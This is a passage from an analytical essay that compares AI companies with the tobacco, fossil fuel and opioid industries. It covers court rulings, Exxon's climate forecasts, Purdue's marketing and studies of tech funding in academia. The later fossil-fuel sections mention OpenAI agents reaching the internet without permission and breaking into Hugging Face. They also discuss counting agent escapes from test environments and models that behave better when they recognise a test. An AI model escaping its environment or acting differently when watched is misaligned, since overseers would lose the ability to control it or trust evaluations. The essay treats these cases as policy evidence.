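The Tobacco Institute, on which the companies spent more than $600 million, issued the industry's denials and tried to discredit scientists who disagreed. The council's "special projects" produced favorable results and expert witnesses for lawsuits. As evidence against secondhand smoke grew, the companies created the Center for Indoor Air Research, whose influential papers did not disclose the connection to tobacco. British American Tobacco privately described the aim of an international committee it belonged to as "throwing up a smoke screen".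 A senior Philip Morris executive said these efforts gave smokers "a psychological crutch" and a reason to keep smoking.

Few researchers besides Kehoe studied the health effects of lead, but many independent researchers found early on that smoking was harmful, so the tobacco companies had to obscure their findings.

### Seven executives and a settlement

On 14 April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told a US House of Representatives subcommittee, under oath, that they believed nicotine was not addictive. Prosecutors never charged any of them with perjury, which would have required proving that they didn't believe what they said. Testimony to Congress is also hard to use as evidence of fraud, because US law protects attempts to influence legislators. When the government later sued, the trial judge left six instances of such testimony out of her list of fraudulent acts. The D.C. Circuit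 did not decide whether the law required her to exclude them, but said that the protection doesn't cover deliberate falsehoods.

The archives opened in two stages. A paralegal had copied thousands of pages of Brown & Williamson's files, and in 1995 researchers published the first studies of them. By then states were suing to recover the cost of treating smokers. Four states settled separately, and in November 1998 the other 46 signed the Master Settlement Agreement.

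The companies admitted nothing in that agreement, but it required them to publish internal documents. *From the tobacco industry's uses of science for public relations purposes* credits this requirement with letting researchers understand how the industry worked internally. For anyone trying to establish that the companies knowingly caused harm, the requirement was more useful than the payments. In 2006 a court added 15 years of public access, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al* (2006).

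### What Judge Kessler found

The US government sued the manufacturers in September 1999 under a racketeering law that Congress had written to fight organised crime. It had to prove that the companies had run a joint scheme to deceive smokers, but not that cigarettes had injured any particular person. Judge Gladys Kessler heard the case without a jury over nine months, with live testimony from 84 witnesses, written testimony from 162 and almost 14,000 exhibits. She published a 1,653-page ruling in August 2006.

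She found that the companies had lied about disease, addiction, their control of nicotine levels, light cigarettes, marketing to young people and secondhand smoke, and had suppressed research and destroyed documents. She wrote that they had known many of the facts "for at least 50 years" (quoted in UPI, 2006). But she found that the government had failed to prove that the companies deliberately held back feasible designs for less hazardous cigarettes.

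The appeal judges explained how a court can establish what a corporation knew. If a company's research keeps pointing to one conclusion, its internal memos accept that conclusion, and a senior executive then tells the public the opposite, a court may infer that the executive meant to deceive, even without proof that the executive saw a particular memo. Some of the evidence was more direct. In 1971 the president of Philip Morris, Joseph Cullman, denied on television that cigarettes endangered pregnant women or their babies, although his head of research had told him otherwise two years before. The judges doubted the looser theory that a court can establish a corporation's intent by combining what separate employees knew, but their ruling didn't depend on it.

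Two of the defences the court rejected could easily reappear in cases about other products. The companies said that scientists had reached no consensus on secondhand smoke until 1986. The court answered that what mattered was the companies' own knowledge, and in 1980 a Philip Morris scientist had privately praised a study that found lung damage in exposed non-smokers. The companies also argued that their denials could not have mattered, since everybody knew smoking was dangerous. The court held that a false statement matters if a reasonable buyer would care about the subject, whether or not the buyer believes it.

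The companies told the appeals court that they were not challenging any finding of fact. In May 2009 the court unanimously upheld the fraud ruling against the manufacturers. It also dismissed the Tobacco Institute and the Council for Tobacco Research from the case, since by then they existed only to wind up their affairs, and sent four points about remedies back to Kessler. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010.

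Even this record is incomplete. The Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies* reports that eleven Philip Morris executives and officers broke an order to preserve documents. Kessler barred them from testifying and fined the company $2.75 million.

The ruling cost the companies little. The government had sought $280 billion of past profits, but an appeals court decided that the racketeering law allowed only orders that prevent future violations. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* contrasted Kessler's harsh remarks with the minor sanctions she imposed. The 1998 settlement cost the companies much more, though it involved no court findings.

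### The admission

Liggett, a small manufacturer, broke with the rest of the industry in 1997 by admitting that smoking causes cancer and is addictive. It also helped the states and the federal government against its rivals, and Kessler decided that it needed no court order to keep it honest. In October 1999, three weeks after the federal government sued, Philip Morris acknowledged on its website an overwhelming medical and scientific consensus that smoking causes lung cancer and other diseases.

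Kessler also ordered the companies to publish corrections, and they fought over the wording for more than a decade. In 2015 the appeals court ruled that she could not make them announce that they had "deliberately deceived the American public", but it allowed a statement that they had designed cigarettes to be addictive (Justia's *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2015)). The companies had to put the corrections on their websites and packs in 2018, and in about 200,000 shops from 2023, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. Racketeering Verdict*. The corrections begin with a line saying that a federal court ordered the companies to make them, and then describe the diseases that smoking causes (reprinted in Wigmore's *RICO Decision Against the Tobacco Companies*).

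### Technology companies' money in universities

*The Grey Hoodie Project*, by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, asks whether technology companies influence academic AI research as tobacco companies influenced health research. The paper is named after Project Whitecoat, in which Philip Morris looked for European scientists with no tobacco connections who might testify against limits on secondhand smoke.

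*The Grey Hoodie Project: Big Tobacco, Big Tech, and the Threat on Academic Integrity* searched the published CVs of 267 research professors in the computer science departments of MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for funding from 14 technology companies, including Google, Facebook and OpenAI. Of the 149 professors whose funding could be established, 77 (52%) had received a grant or award from one of these companies. Including graduate funding and past jobs raised the share to 84%. Among professors who had written at least one paper on AI ethics, 58% had direct funding and 97% had some financial link. Of 17 opinion pieces on the ethics of AI in the journals *Nature* and *Science*, 10 had at least one author with such a link.

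These percentages leave out the professors whose funding was unknown, 118 in the main count. The true share would be 29% if none of them took company money and 73% if all of them did. The 97% is 32 people out of 33, and it includes people whose only tie was an old summer internship as well as those with current research grants. The study also has little evidence that companies were courting critics in particular. Among all professors working on AI, 48 of the 83 with known funding, also 58%, had company grants.

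The Abdallas acknowledged the limits of the tobacco comparison. They said they could not show that technology companies intended to influence academics, because no lawsuit had brought out the internal documents. They accepted that technology companies are widely thought to have done more good than harm, that the damage is harder to point to than a smoker's death, and that four elite universities do not represent all of academia. They also said they chose tobacco partly for its effect on readers. Computer scientists who saw early drafts had trusted peer review to catch any bias, and the mention of cigarettes made them take conflicts of interest more seriously.

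"The Grey Hoodie Project" uses readers' disgust at tobacco companies' funding of academics to prompt scrutiny of Big Tech's funding. That works as teaching, but disgust at cigarette companies is not evidence about Google. The case against tobacco funding rests on comparisons of the research itself. Researchers found, for example, that industry-sponsored symposia on secondhand smoke were more one-sided and of lower quality than others. "The Grey Hoodie Project" did not compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded AI researchers, and its data end in 2020, before Anthropic existed and before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The December 2025 report that OpenAI had become hesitant to publish unwelcome economic findings is closer to the tobacco pattern, but it concerns the company's own staff rather than outside academics.

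### How far the comparison holds

The ratings depend heavily on which AI harm a critic means.

| Feature of the tobacco case | Present harm | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong causal evidence | Unknown | Partial match | Mismatch |
| Companies held evidence that outsiders lacked | Partial match | Partial match | Partial match |
| Senior executives denied the danger | Unknown | Mismatch | Mismatch |
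| Companies paid for research in order to create doubt | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Rivals agreed not to compete on safety | Mismatch | Mismatch | Mismatch |

Present harm has the most unknowns, and the D.C. Circuit's reasoning shows what evidence would resolve them. A critic of OpenAI would need test results from before a release, internal messages accepting that the chatbot was harming people, and a public assurance from someone senior that it was not. The eight states say that OpenAI misled the public about safety, and discovery may show whether such test results and messages exist. Under the court's reasoning on secondhand smoke, a company whose own data showed the harm could not defend a denial by pointing out that psychiatrists still disagreed.

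The court also held that a partly true statement can be fraud if the speaker means it to mislead. Anthropic's public statement that AI was not yet speeding up its research "by a factor of 2" is arguably a partial truth of that kind. But Anthropic had shown METR its private figures, and the cigarette companies did nothing comparable with their nicotine research.

The tobacco and AI cases differ most in causal evidence. Researchers could copy Doll and Hill's design by asking patients admitted after a suicide attempt, and similar patients admitted for something else, how much they had used chatbots. The results would be much harder to interpret, because despair may well lead people to use chatbots, whereas lung cancer cannot have caused smoking that began thirty years earlier. The companies also hold most of the records that better studies would need, so the lack of proof is weaker evidence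 in their favour than it would be if outsiders had been able to study those records. There has also been less time to gather evidence, since ChatGPT was released only in November 2022, while people had smoked cigarettes in large numbers for decades before Doll and Hill's 1950 study.

Loss of control has no equivalent of the 1950 studies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that the field lacks a rigorous science of AI evaluation, so even companies' private tests cannot give them the kind of evidence Reynolds got from Teague's survey. The charge of "denial of proven harm" therefore does not fit an AI company's position on loss of control, and recklessness remains the better charge.

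Researchers could also count the deaths from smoking, which were about 440,000 a year in the United States when Gottlieb and colleagues wrote. Smokers who quit lowered their risk. Nobody can count deaths this way for a product with as many uses as an AI model.

The benefits of cigarettes and AI models differ just as much. Much of a cigarette's benefit to a regular smoker was relief from the craving that earlier cigarettes had caused, while AI models do a wide range of useful work. That difference undermines any argument that AI companies should be treated as outcasts or that their product has no legitimate use, but it does much less to excuse secrecy. A company with a useful product can still mislead people about the product's dangers, and its customers may need the truth more than smokers did because they have good reasons to keep using it.

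## Fossil fuels and forecasts of future harm

Of the five past industries, fossil fuels are the closest to AI developers on loss of control. Most of the evidence about loss of control concerns something that has not happened yet, and the same was true of global warming when the Exxon scientist James Black briefed his company's management committee on the greenhouse effect in July 1977. Doll and Hill could compare patients who had lung cancer with patients who did not, but nobody in 1977 could point to a person whom global warming had injured. Black had only theory and forecasts, though many scientists expected carbon dioxide from fossil fuels to make the Earth noticeably warmer within a few decades.

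### Warnings before 1977

The historian Benjamin Franta found that the American Petroleum Institute, the US oil industry's main trade association, had heard about the danger of global warming since the 1950s. In 1959 the physicist Edward Teller told an oil industry conference in New York that a 10% rise in carbon dioxide would be enough to melt the icecap and submerge the city. In 1968 scientists hired by the institute reported that significant temperature changes were almost certain by 2000.

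Teller was right that the planet would warm, but he greatly overestimated how fast the ice would melt. Atmospheric carbon dioxide has risen by more than a third since he spoke, and New York is not submerged. An oil executive at the time would have had good reason to doubt his forecast, but should still have taken the problem seriously.

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) cites Franta's work alongside similar findings about the coal industry in the 1960s, General Motors, Ford and the French oil company Total in the 1970s, and Shell in the 1980s. Most of these findings concern written statements, such as a memo mentioning the greenhouse effect, whereas Exxon left numerical projections that outsiders can check against how the climate later changed.

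### Scoring Exxon's forecasts

Supran and colleagues reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers by scientists at Exxon and at ExxonMobil, which Exxon and Mobil formed by merging in 1999. Seven internal memos and five published papers, dated from 1977 to 2003, contained forecasts of global temperature. They included 16 projections in total, because some gave separate versions for high and low emissions. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the projections, usually with academic co-authors, and had taken the other four from outside researchers.

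A forecast of warming can be wrong because scientists misjudged how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, or because they misjudged how much fuel people would burn. Suppose a model predicts 0.8°C of warming from a given rise in carbon dioxide, but the gas rises by only half as much and the world warms by 0.4°C. The temperature forecast was too high, but the model was right about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide.

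The researchers therefore scored each projection twice, from its publication until 2019 or the end of the forecast. They measured the warming per decade, and then the warming relative to the extra heat that human emissions had trapped, which corrects for wrong assumptions about emissions. They counted a projection as accurate if statistical uncertainty could explain its difference from the observed trend, using the usual 95% standard. They also tallied the results in two ways, because high and low versions of the same forecast are not really independent.

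| What they counted | Accurate on warming per decade | Accurate after adjusting for emissions |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 projections | 10 (63%) | 12 (75%) |
| 12 sets, with versions of the same forecast combined | 10 (83%) | 9 (75%) |

This gives the study's headline range of 63% to 83%. The projections averaged 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19 ± 0.03°C for 18 academic and government models from 1970 to 2007.

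The study also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its error with that of a forecast of no change. If a model is typically wrong by 0.1°C and the forecast of no change is wrong by 0.4°C, the model's error is three quarters smaller, so it scores 75%. A perfect forecast scores 100%, and one that does worse than assuming no change scores below zero.

Exxon's projections averaged 67% on both measures. Those from its own models averaged 72% on the first and 75% on the second. The outside models averaged 69%. Projections by James Hansen, the NASA scientist whose 1988 testimony to Congress made global warming front-page news, scored 38% to 66% on the first measure, depending on the emissions he assumed.

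Exxon's scientists made other predictions that held up. In reports and a paper from 1979 to 1985, they estimated that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, give or take five years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, announced in 1995 that it had detected a human effect. Exxon's scientists also rejected the idea of a coming ice age, which about 14% of the scientific papers from 1965 to 1977 had anticipated.

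The worst forecast was the one Black brought to Exxon's managers in 1977. It overestimated the warming and scored below zero, which means that assuming no warming would have predicted temperatures better. By the early 1980s the forecasts were much better. In 1982 many of Exxon's managers received a briefing, marked as proprietary, with a graph that later scored 82%. The date at which Exxon "knew" is therefore closer to 1982 than to 1977.

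Supran and Oreskes have given expert input to some of the lawsuits against the oil companies, so they are not neutral. But the documents are public and anyone can repeat the arithmetic. A harder problem is that a forecast's accuracy in 2019 doesn't show how confident anyone was in 1982, since a lucky guess can also be accurate. The range the scientists gave at the time is better evidence of their confidence. Their uncertainty was about 21% either way, compared with 16% for independent academics, and their range excluded zero warming.

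### The advertisements

From the 1970s, Mobil and later ExxonMobil bought regular space on the editorial page of the *New York Times* for short essays in the style of opinion articles. The Intercept (2019) lists some of the titles on climate, including "Apocalypse no" and "Reset the alarm".

Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, compared these "advertorials" with the company's other writing, 187 documents in all. They coded each document's position on whether climate change is real and human-caused. Of the documents that took a position, 83% of the peer-reviewed papers and 80% of the internal documents accepted that it is both. Only 12% of the advertorials did, and 81% expressed doubt.

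ExxonMobil disputed the study, and Vijay Swarup, one of its research executives, published a critical comment in the same journal. One real weakness of the study is that Exxon and Mobil merged only in 1999. Mobil placed most of the earlier advertorials, while most of the internal documents came from Exxon, so the comparison could be between what Exxon knew and what Mobil said. Supran and Oreskes responded in *Addendum to 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* with further documents showing that Mobil had also done mainstream climate research before the merger.

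Statements by the merged company's chief executives don't have this problem. In 1999 Lee Raymond said that climate projections came from "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". In 2015 his successor, Rex Tillerson, said nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, because "the models simply are not that good". Exxon itself had projected in 1982 that the difference would be about 1.3°C. A 1988 internal memo had proposed that the company "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect.

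Other companies made similar arguments through a lobby, the Global Climate Coalition, which ran from 1989 to 2002. Its members included oil, coal and car companies, and it opposed the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set limits on rich countries' emissions. The coalition told politicians and journalists that scientists did not understand well how greenhouse gases affected the climate. In 1995 its own scientific advisers wrote in a draft for members that the basic science was "well established and cannot be denied". The *New York Times* published the draft in 2009. The advisers did think the size of future warming was uncertain, which was fair in 1995, but the coalition's public material also questioned the basic science.

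### Exxon's defence

In 2016 an Exxon spokesman, Alan Jeffers, called it absurd to suggest that the company had definitive knowledge of human-caused climate change "before the world's scientists" (quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pressure on Exxon Over Climate Change Intensifies With New Documents*). The scoring study supports him. Exxon knew about as much as academic and government scientists, and it published much of its research. The projection with the highest score, 99%, came from a 1985 paper by an Exxon scientist and an academic, published by the US Department of Energy. President Johnson's science advisers had described the greenhouse effect in 1965, and in 1979 a National Academy of Sciences panel estimated how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause.

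So private knowledge is a weaker charge against Exxon than against the cigarette companies, which understood nicotine better than the Surgeon General did. A stronger charge against Exxon is that it publicly contradicted findings it accepted internally. Publication in a scientific journal doesn't answer this charge, because far more voters read the *New York Times* than climate journals. Exxon had also calculated how much carbon people could still burn while keeping warming under 2°C. Supran and colleagues found no sign that it warned its investors about this limit, which implied that some of its oil might never be worth selling.

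Customers also needed the fuel to heat their homes and get to work, and in the 1980s they had few alternatives. Even complete honesty from Exxon might not have changed what they bought. But the advertisements were largely about policy, and people who keep buying petrol can still vote for a fuel tax or for research into alternatives.

It is hard to show how much harm the advertising did. Governments that had the same science also did very little, and nobody can know how much sooner emissions would have fallen if Exxon had been frank in the 1990s. The evidence that the companies' statements delayed action by a particular number of years is weaker than the very strong evidence that fossil fuels warm the planet. Plaintiffs who sue over deception need to show some such delay.

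### Exxon's win in New York

In the first of these cases to reach trial, New York's attorney general accused Exxon of telling shareholders that it planned for one future cost of climate regulation while using lower figures in its own calculations. Judge Barry Ostrager heard the case without a jury in October and November 2019. The state dropped two of its four claims, both for fraud, in its closing argument. In a court filing, ExxonMobil (2020) presented this as a concession that the state had no evidence of intent to deceive. Ostrager dismissed the other two claims in December 2019, as Stempel (2021) reported for Reuters.

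Ostrager wrote that this was "a securities fraud case, not a climate change case", so his ruling doesn't settle what Exxon knew about the climate or whether it misled the public. The ruling still matters to critics because the state had what looked like the standard proof of concealment, a public number that differed from the internal one. Ostrager accepted that the two sets of figures served different purposes and found that they would not have misled a reasonable investor. Someone who finds a similar gap in an AI company's files would first need to check that both numbers measure the same thing.

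Exxon has since won another investor case, over its climate accounting. According to Paul, Weiss (2026), the law firm that defended it, the judge refused to let shareholders sue as a group because the statements at issue had not affected the share price.

### Boulder and the other climate suits

Cities, counties and states have brought dozens of other suits, most of which ask the companies to pay for damage from climate change. By December 2026 no jury had decided whether an oil company deceived the public about climate change.

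The most important case is *Suncor v. Boulder County*. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued Exxon and the Canadian oil company Suncor in 2018 over the local costs of climate change, including those of wildfires. The companies argue that federal law rules out such suits because a state court would in effect be regulating emissions worldwide. The Colorado Supreme Court rejected this argument five to two in May 2025, without deciding whether Boulder should win. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the decision and heard argument on 5 October 2026. It had not ruled by early December.

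*Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* (Drugmand, 2026) reports that several justices seemed sceptical of the companies' broadest argument, that the structure of the Constitution alone bars the suit. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, though, pointed to a "wall of precedents" limiting what states can do about pollution that crosses their borders. Some justices asked whether the Supreme Court could hear the case before the Colorado courts had finished with it. Justice Samuel Alito, who owns shares in another oil company, is not taking part, so a four-four tie is possible and would leave the Colorado ruling in place. *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026) counts more than two dozen similar claims that the decision could stop or allow to proceed.

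Boulder's lawyer told the justices that the case was about deception and not emissions. That description may help Boulder avoid federal law, but it is awkward because the trial judge dismissed Boulder's claim under Colorado's consumer protection law in 2024. Climate Litigation Database's *Suncor Energy (U.S.A.) Inc. v. County Commissioners of Boulder County* records that the statements Boulder cited as misleading were more than four years old when it sued, and that the claim was not specific enough for an accusation of fraud. The judge let Boulder try again and allowed its claims for nuisance, trespass and conspiracy to continue.

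Some state courts are moving ahead in the meantime:

- In Oregon, a judge ruled on 2 November 2026 that Multnomah County could pursue a claim for more than $51 billion over harms that include the deadly heatwave of 2021. According to the county's press release (Multnomah County (2026)), she reasoned that the alleged wrong was the companies' misleading statements, and that emissions were only a step in how those statements caused harm.
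- In Washington State, a judge has set a trial for February 2028 in two tribes' suits against Exxon, Chevron and others. The companies had asked for October 2029, Law360's *Oil Titans Denied 2029 Trial Date In Wash. Tribes' Climate Suits* reports.
- Massachusetts sued Exxon in 2019 for deceiving consumers and investors. In October 2026 its lawyers filed documents about the company's internal deliberations that the public had not seen before (Kusnetz, in *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil*).

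The Massachusetts filing shows that the record of what Exxon knew is still incomplete. Supran and colleagues could score only the forecasts that were public when they wrote.

The climate litigation so far gives little support to predictions that courts will make AI companies pay for a catastrophe. Oil companies accurately forecast warming in internal documents more than forty years ago. The warming has since been measured and the documents are public, but the companies are still arguing over whether federal law allows the cases. The nonprofits that sued the AI developers in November 2026 have neither a measured harm nor comparable documents.

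### Ratings for loss of control

| Feature of the fossil fuel case | AI companies and loss of control | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Companies had forecasts of harm before people felt it | Companies have experiments, early incidents and forecasts | Match |
| Harm reaches people who never bought the product | It would reach everyone | Match |
| Forecasts rested on settled physics | Nobody has a comparable theory of how future AI systems will behave | Mismatch |
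| Outsiders could make equally good forecasts | Outsiders lack data on unreleased models | Partial match |
| Executives publicly contradicted their scientists' forecasts | Several chief executives warn of catastrophe | Mismatch |
| Companies lobbied together against regulation | Companies and their investors fund opposing sides | Partial match |

The two similarities support the fairly strong conclusion that an absence of injuries is no reason to ignore a forecast. Waiting for flooded cities before acting on Exxon's 1982 graph would have been a mistake, because much of the damage was already unavoidable once people could feel it. Users also can't protect everyone else by choosing carefully.

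Waiting is a worse policy for the risk of losing control of AI than for climate change. Warming builds up over decades, so governments that missed the first warning got many more, and cutting emissions late still helps. A loss of control might also come gradually, through many small incidents, but it could be sudden.

Exxon's scientists could calculate how much heat a doubling of carbon dioxide would trap, about 3.7 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. They were mainly uncertain about how far the temperature would rise in response and how soon. An AI developer who fears loss of control has no similar calculation to start from, which limits the common comparison between what AI companies "know" about catastrophe and what Exxon knew about warming.

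### What would make AI forecasts scorable

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* treats prediction and modelling as evidence for policy, alongside observed harms, and acknowledges that experts disagree about the probability of severe harm from AI. Some AI executives also forecast the odds of disaster in interviews, but it is almost impossible to measure the accuracy of these forecasts.

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2036 at 10% and another puts it at 1%. If no catastrophe happens by then, the first had given that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99%. Someone who began by trusting the two forecasters equally should now favour the second by only 52% to 48%, a small change after ten years. If the catastrophe does happen, the first forecaster looks much better, but there may be nobody able to use the result. Exxon's 1982 graph, by contrast, showed a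 predicted temperature for every year, so each new temperature reading tested it.

AI forecasters could copy this by predicting smaller, more frequent events. OpenAI's agents reached the internet without permission before they broke into Hugging Face, so a company could forecast how many times per 10,000 test runs its agents will escape their test environment next year, then publish the actual count. The baseline is a forecast that the rate will not change, and a company that cannot beat it doesn't understand the problem well enough for its reassurances to be trusted.

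These forecasts would need the same correction that Supran and colleagues made for emissions. Suppose a company forecasts 20 escapes, then introduces better monitoring and records five. The company may have been wrong about how the models behave, or it may have been right about that but not accounted for the better monitoring. To tell which, it has to state its assumptions about the models' abilities and the safeguards in advance.

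Measurement is harder for AI than for the climate. Measuring the Earth's temperature doesn't change it, but researchers have found that advanced models can often tell a test from real use and may behave better in the test. A falling escape rate could mean that the models have become safer or that they have become better at recognising tests. Counting incidents in ordinary use avoids some of this problem, though a company can count only the incidents it notices.

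Nobody knows how to turn a rate of escapes into a probability of catastrophe, even if forecasts of escapes prove accurate for a long time. The rate could rise a hundredfold with nothing worse than stolen passwords, or one escape could be disastrous. Climate scientists could link each step from fuel burned to gas in the air to heat trapped to temperature, and test the steps separately. They were less sure about the last step, from temperature to damage, which is still the most disputed part of climate economics. For loss of control, almost every step is that uncertain. Independent groups of experts also don't arrive at similar numbers, whereas the 18 outside climate models did.

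Anthropic has already published a numerical threshold for accelerated research. When it said in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, it relied on what it expected from future models. METR or another evaluator could check within a year or two whether the pace of research had at least doubled. But this would test a forecast of research speed, which is much easier to predict than a disaster, and outsiders could not learn much from the result while most of the evidence stays redacted.

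Companies also have a legal reason not to write such forecasts down. The memos that let researchers score Exxon's forecasts are now exhibits in lawsuits against it, and an AI company that records a 5% chance of a serious escape and releases the model anyway has made a recklessness case easier to prove. A law requiring the forecasts would weaken this incentive, because a company could no longer protect itself by keeping no record. AI forecasts could also be scored sooner than Exxon's. Supran and colleagues needed four decades of temperatures to score Exxon's first forecasts, but AI companies release new models every few months, so a forecaster's record on small incidents could be useful within two or three years.

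## Opioids and a regulator that approved the product

Purdue Pharma needed approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it could sell OxyContin. Oil companies, cigarette makers and leaded petrol makers had not needed similar approval for their products. Purdue companies also pleaded guilty to crimes in 2007 and 2020, so a reader can start from facts they admitted in court.

### What the FDA approved

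OxyContin is a tablet that releases oxycodone, an older morphine-like painkiller, over twelve hours. According to the *Agreed Statement of Facts* (2007) filed in the US District Court for the Western District of Virginia, Purdue applied for approval in December 1994. Its trials showed that a tablet every twelve hours was as safe and effective as ordinary oxycodone every six. Purdue had no trial showing that OxyContin was less addictive, less open to abuse or less likely to cause withdrawal than other painkillers, and it did not tell the FDA that it had one.

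The FDA's reviewers noticed the gap. One wrote, "I would not allow a 'better' claim", and reviewers also advised the agency to limit competitive promotion. But in December 1995 the FDA approved a package insert stating that the tablet's delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug". The idea was plausible because people who abuse opioids want a fast high, but crushing the tablet released twelve hours' worth of oxycodone at once.

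When Purdue first pleaded guilty, a senior Justice Department official said it had "abused the drug approval process", which is only partly fair as a description of the 1995 decision. The FDA knew that Purdue had no comparative trials and still allowed the sentence. Purdue also helped the FDA complete its internal safety and efficacy reviews, and the medical officer who oversaw the application later worked for the company. Most of the deception that Purdue admitted came after approval, in what its staff told doctors.

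### What the sales force told doctors

In early 1995 Purdue's market researchers asked 40 doctors what they thought of using OxyContin for pain unrelated to cancer. Some worried about addiction, and the researchers reported that the drug's biggest drawback was "the abuse potential". The sales campaign addressed that worry. Purdue admitted that from December 1995 to June 2001 some of its supervisors and employees, intending to defraud or mislead, promoted OxyContin as less addictive than other painkillers. Sales representatives told some doctors that it caused no "buzz" and that they could use it to "weed out" addicts. They also said that abusers would struggle to extract the oxycodone for injection. Purdue's own study had found that a person could extract about 68% of it by crushing a tablet, stirring it in water and drawing the liquid through cotton.

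The FDA caught one misleading claim. Purdue's draft launch material graphed OxyContin's blood levels on a logarithmic scale, which makes peaks look flatter, and claimed "fewer 'peaks and valleys'" than ordinary oxycodone. The agency suggested plotting both drugs on the graph, and in January 1996 Purdue said it had deleted the claim. Nearly three years later, a pharmacist hired by Purdue showed its district sales managers a graph that exaggerated the difference between the two drugs, and told them that smoother blood levels meant less euphoria and less abuse. From 1999 some new sales representatives drew their own versions during training. Regulators find it much harder to check a salesperson's sketches in a doctor's office than a brochure.

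Purdue also stayed silent when doing so helped the company. In 1997, some of its staff acknowledged that many doctors wrongly thought oxycodone was weaker than morphine, and said they did not want to correct this. Taken orally, oxycodone is about one and a half times as strong as morphine per milligram.

### What the trials showed

The admitted facts do not support the claim, made by Grey and Segerie and many others, that drug companies learned of OxyContin's addiction risks "through clinical trials". A Purdue trial found signs of withdrawal, which is a different problem from addiction. Patients who take an opioid for weeks can become physically dependent, so stopping suddenly makes them ill. Addiction means compulsive use despite harm, and many dependent patients never develop it.

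The trial tested OxyContin on 133 people with osteoarthritis, and 106 of them went on to a long-term phase with scheduled breaks from the drug. In January 1997 Purdue reported to the FDA that no investigator had recorded "withdrawal syndrome" during the breaks. The same report listed symptoms in 28 patients, most often nervousness and insomnia. In February 1999 a British affiliate told Purdue that eight patients had symptoms that might have come from withdrawal. The affiliate cautioned that some symptoms could be returning pain, and did not expect dependence to be a clinical problem as long as patients did not stop abruptly.

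In March 2000 a medical journal published an article about the trial, drafted with help from Purdue staff. The article concluded that patients on less than 60 milligrams a day could stop without tapering the dose, which the affiliate had advised against. Purdue sent it to its whole sales force that June. In February 2001 another internal review listed eleven patients with possible withdrawal symptoms. An employee asked whether to write up the data or whether this would "add to the current negative press", and a supervisor decided against it. Over the next few months Purdue gave its representatives another 10,615 copies of the article.

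The article has not been retracted. Kolodny (2026) and seven co-signatories, including two of its original authors, asked *JAMA Internal Medicine* in July to retract or correct it. According to Retraction Watch's *JAMA journal won’t retract oxycodone paper despite author request, citing no ‘falsification’*, the journal refused because it saw no fabricated or falsified data. One of the two authors, Roy Fleischmann, then withdrew his support for retraction and called the manuscript "100% accurate". Kolodny has been an expert witness against opioid makers, but Purdue admitted to the missing analyses, so his main point does not depend on his credibility. An article can report its numbers correctly and still mislead doctors by leaving out what the sponsor knew.

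The correct charge against Purdue is therefore that it advertised a safety advantage it had never tested. Purdue and doctors already knew that oxycodone was addictive, because US law put it in the most tightly controlled class of prescription medicines.

### When Purdue learned of the abuse

Purdue admitted that by March 2000 supervisors and employees in different parts of the company had received reports of abuse and of diversion, the movement of a legal drug into illegal use. Federal prosecutors believed that the company had known for years by then. They made their case in a confidential 2006 memo, which the *New York Times* described in a 2018 article reproduced as the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Origins of an Epidemic*. According to the article, the prosecutors said Purdue knew of "significant" abuse in the first years after 1996 and concealed it. Staff had heard that people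 were crushing and snorting the pills and stealing them from pharmacies, and that police had charged some doctors with selling prescriptions.

On 6 October 2006, a Justice Department lawyer named Ogrosky wrote a second memo, a six-page review of the case. Posner (2020), in *2006 Dept of Justice memo that recommended CRIMINAL charges against PURDUE PHARMA*, reports that it recommended an array of felony charges against top executives. Legal Reader quotes Ogrosky as writing that three executives "had lied to Congress". They had told Congress that they learned of extensive abuse only in 2000.

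The felony case against the executives never reached a court. Time reported that political appointees at the Justice Department turned it down after a private meeting with Purdue's lawyers. According to Advisory Board (2018), the lawyers presented evidence that the executives knew nothing of misuse before 2000, and one of the lawyers pointed out that the defence team had not seen the prosecutors' memo at the time.

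A prosecution memo is stronger evidence than a leaked email because lawyers wrote it after going through company files for years. But it presents only the prosecution's case, which was never tested before a jury. Purdue knew by March 2000 at the latest, and probably earlier, though that is unproven. Historians may settle the date using the Opioid Industry Documents Archive, where the University of California, San Francisco and Johns Hopkins University publish files from opioid lawsuits, much as cigarette companies' files were published.

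### Two guilty pleas and a bankruptcy

In May 2007 the Purdue Frederick Company, an affiliate of Purdue Pharma, pleaded guilty to misbranding OxyContin with intent to defraud or mislead, a felony. Three executives pleaded guilty to the misdemeanour version, which required only that they had been in a position to prevent or correct the misbranding. In the statement they signed for the US District Court for the Western District of Virginia, they did not agree that they had personally known all the facts. The pleas therefore establish that some supervisors and employees committed fraud, but they establish much less about the top executives.

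Purdue Frederick and its executives paid $634.5 million in total, according to the US Attorney's Office for the Western District of Virginia's *Purdue Frederick Company, Inc. and Top Executives Plead Guilty to Misbranding OxyContin* (2007). OxyContin had brought in about $2.8 billion by mid-2001, and Purdue Pharma kept selling it.

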